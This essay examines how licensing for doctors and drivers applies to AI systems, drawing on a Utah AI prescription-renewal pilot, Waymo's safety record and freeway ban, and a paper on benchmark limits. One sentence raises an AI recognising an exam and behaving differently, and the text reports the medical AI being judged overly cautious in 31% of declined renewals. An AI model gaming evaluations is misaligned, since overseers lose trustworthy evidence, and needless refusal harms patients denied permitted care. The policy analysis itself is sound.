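| From there to the decision | A wrong decision affects one person's patients | A wrong decision affects the patients of every copy |

Memorised questions can badly distort an exam score. Suppose an exam has 200 questions and the median human score is 75%. A model has seen 100 of the questions with their answers and gets them all right, but it answers only 55% of the rest correctly. It scores 155 out of 200, or 77.5%, which is above the human median. On an exam of new questions, it would score 55%. People study old papers too, but few could memorise thousands of answers without learning some medicine.

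An examiner can detect this by writing new questions and comparing the two scores. In the example, 100 new questions would reveal the problem at once. The problem is harder to detect if the model has seen similar questions rather than the same ones, because its score on the new questions will also be somewhat too high.

A developer can also benefit from luck, even if its model has memorised nothing. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each able to answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a 200-question exam, their scores will typically vary by about 3 points either way. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 76%, again above the human median. A weak human candidate may also pass after several attempts, but the developer can make all its attempts in an afternoon and report only the best one.

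The next inference, from test results to performance in real work, depends heavily on what examiners leave out. No medical exam tests whether a candidate would notice that a patient who came about his knee has yellow skin, because anyone who has finished medical school would notice. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. Doctronic's system detects such a change only if it asks the right question and the patient knows the answer, or if the change appears in the pharmacy's records.

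Human abilities also tend to occur in familiar combinations. Someone who can explain how two heart drugs interact can almost certainly tell that a child's dose shouldn't exceed an adult's. Examiners rely on such connections when they use 200 questions to judge competence in a whole profession. A model can be excellent at explaining drug interactions and still sometimes miss that a child's dose is too high, and nobody has a reliable list of where such failures occur. An exam for AI therefore has to test simple things that an exam for people can leave out.

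Unlike a doctor, who changes little from one month to the next, an AI system can change overnight. When Doctronic's physicians judged that the AI had been "overly cautious" in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that it could tune the system to approve more. That may well be an improvement, but a tuned system will approve cases that the old one passed to a doctor, and the 91% agreement rate provides no evidence about those cases. Under the agreement, the system is also expected to be updated regularly and trained on clinical outcomes. With yearly retesting, a system could change many times between tests.

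The system may also recognise the exam and behave differently in it, as some learner drivers do.

Finally, copies of an AI system share its faults. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance of misunderstanding when a certain drug is dangerous. About ten will misunderstand, and a pharmacist or colleague who knows better may correct them. If one AI system replaces all 1,000 and also has a 1% chance of the misunderstanding, the expected number of patients at risk is the same, but there is a 99% chance that none of them are at risk and a 1% chance that all of them are. Asking another copy for a second opinion won't help. A licensing board can tolerate passing a few incompetent doctors each year because other institutions limit the damage each can do. It should want much stronger evidence before it passes a single system that will treat everybody.

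### Where AI makes a better candidate

An AI system can take a test thousands of times. An examiner who watches a learner drive once can't tell whether the learner would pass 61% of such tests or 90%. If an automated driver took 1,000 such tests, the examiner would know its pass rate to within about 3 percentage points. Most of the tests would have to be simulations, which may not closely resemble real roads, but no human candidate could provide nearly as much data.

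Examiners can also give AI systems tests that would be too dangerous or tedious for a person to agree to. An examiner can simulate a child running in front of a car 500 times, in different light and at different speeds. She can give a medical system the same case with the patient's age, wording or accent changed, to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't, which is harder to test in a human candidate who remembers the first version.

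Records are better too. A doctor who renewed a prescription in March may not remember in October what she asked the patient. Doctronic has to log every decision point and make the logs available for review, so an investigator can see what the system asked and what the patient answered. (Utah has, however, exempted the AI from the usual duty of a telehealth provider to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.)

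These records make it practical to retest a system after every change. The 1,250 cases that physicians review in the first two phases could become an exam that the next version completes within hours. Licensing boards could not retest doctors each time they learn something new. The state should withhold some of the cases from the company, which might otherwise tune its system until it passes them.

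An AI candidate's mistakes are also easier to correct, at least in principle. A hospital has to teach each doctor who misunderstands a drug, while a developer can fix the same fault in every copy of a system at once, provided that the change doesn't break something else.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Driving has produced more evidence about autonomous AI than medicine has. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much stronger evidence of safe driving than any learner's test provides. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison depends on matching the roads and conditions, but only a very large matching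 error could account for such a difference.

On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no crashes or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

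The good record and the ban are compatible, because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects common situations. A car can handle those very well and still misread a rare one. A driving examiner doesn't check whether a learner would try to drive past a line of police cars, since almost every adult knows what the police want. Several cars entered the same closure, which also suggests that they shared a fault. In a group of human drivers, someone would probably have noticed the problem and stopped.

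Even this record is too short to judge the rarest harms. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, 270 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million, roughly the human rate. The mileage can therefore support a strong conclusion about injuries but only a weak one about deaths, unless death and injury rates rise and fall together. They probably do to some extent, because fatal crashes are mostly more severe versions of the crashes that injure people.

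California withdrew permission for the cars to use one kind of road but let them keep driving on city streets, where the evidence for them was better. This response was more precise than taking away a licence.

### Does safety testing need a causal theory?

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of testing can establish that this kind of AI is safe. They start from two kinds of regulation that work, crash tests and drug trials. In both, a causal theory connects the test to untested cases. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a slower crash puts less force on a car, and a car that protects its passengers when it hits a barrier at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. In a drug trial, researchers know that a drug's effect depends on things like body weight, so they can choose patients who represent the people who will take the drug.

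Nobody has such a theory for a neural network, which learns whatever patterns happen to work. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children with some dangerous requests, such as one for help with building a bomb, and some harmless ones, such as one for a cake recipe. The toy refuses all the dangerous requests and answers all the harmless ones. But every dangerous request contains the word "help" and none of the harmless ones do, so the toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. In that case, it would answer "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real models have learned similar shortcuts. Some tended to answer "yes" to any question about a picture that contained "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed.

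They conclude that we cannot currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a system will behave in future. For uses where a failure would be very serious, they want a person to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the system does in tests. For other uses, they propose warning labels like those on cigarettes.

The toy shows that a bad test can mislead, but the regulator could have found this shortcut by adding a few requests without the word "help". Each varied request that the toy handles correctly rules out more shortcuts. More importantly, estimating a failure rate doesn't require a theory of what causes the failures. If testers draw cases at random from real use, they can use ordinary statistics to bound how often the system fails in such cases, however it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.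 Driving examiners also test learners without a theory of how their brains work, although they know a lot about how people generally behave.

Stanovsky and colleagues respond to the comparison with people by pointing out that the law relies on holding individuals responsible after the fact, and that punishment can't reform an AI. This is true, and it is a reason to watch the system closely and hold its developer responsible, but it doesn't show that tests of the system are uninformative. They also warn that developers who keep modifying a model until it passes will end up with one that suits the test. This is a serious problem for a fixed benchmark, as the 20 versions on the exam showed.

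Staged deployment largely keeps developers from tailoring a system to the test, because each stage uses new patients or new roads that they couldn't have prepared for. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) describes its agreements as controlled tests of this kind. Legion's pass marks show that such a test can distinguish between high and low rates of disagreement with physicians without any theory. To pass, the system may disagree with physicians on at most 4 of the first 250 requests and 9 of the next 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. If the true rate is 0.5%, it has about a 96% chance of passing both.

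This reply holds only if later cases resemble the earlier ones and nobody changes the system in between. The checks can also miss rare harms. Suppose one renewal in 2,000 is dangerous, perhaps because a patient on a blood thinner has developed an ulcer. There is a better than even chance that the 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases would include no such case. If the agreement's figures apply to the whole list of some 190 medicines, there would also be fewer than seven patients per medicine on average. Nonalgorithmic describes the figures as applying to each group of medicines separately, which would make the test much stronger. In the third phase, physicians who checked 10% of renewals would find a dangerous one about once for every 20,000 renewals the system handled.

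Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore right about extrapolation. An engineer can use physics to predict how a car will fare in a crash slower than the one she tested, but Waymo had no comparable theory to predict how its cars would respond to a closed freeway. Without a causal theory, evidence from staged deployment covers only the conditions in which people have watched the system work, and a licence should cover no more than that. Such a licence is still far more permissive than requiring a person to approve everything. That requirement would keep Doctronic in its first phase permanently, and the rural clinic in Bergman's example would need the doctors it has been unable to find.

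### The parts of licensing that carry over

Supervised practice is the part of licensing that carries over best to AI systems. Different supervisors hold new doctors to different standards, but the same reviewers can apply one standard to thousands of an AI system's logged decisions. The results still depend on who the reviewers are. Doctronic employs its physician reviewers, and Michelle Mello of Stanford has criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The volunteers' review partly addresses that criticism, but it would be more useful if the state had said in advance what result would stop the pilot.

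Limits on scope also work for AI systems, and can be tighter than for people. A medical licence is broad because the state trusts a doctor to know what she can't do. A state can restrict an AI to a list of medicines, and Utah has already removed several from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The licence should cover one version of a system in one setting, since the same model may perform quite differently with other instructions or other patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting sepsis, to show that good results reported by a vendor don't guarantee good results in another hospital.

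Exams are the part of licensing that works least well for AI systems. They are still useful for screening, because a system that fails the USMLE should not treat patients. But a pass is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person, who has also been through medical school and has a lifetime of ordinary experience.

Withdrawing a licence takes effect even faster for AI than for people, since a developer can switch off every copy at once. But suspending a system that serves half a state may leave people without medicine, a more serious harm than the inconvenience patients face when one doctor is suspended. Regulators will therefore be more reluctant to suspend a system the more widely it is used. Partial measures like California's make it easier to act early, as would requiring every clinic that uses AI to keep a way for patients to reach a human clinician.

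The threat of being sued will carry over to AI systems only if someone is clearly liable. Bressman and colleagues propose holding the supervising clinician and institution liable for high-risk tasks, and the developer liable as the system becomes more independent. In Utah, the agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the company's terms of service deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. A doctor who required patients to accept such terms before renewing a prescription would soon face questions from her licensing board.
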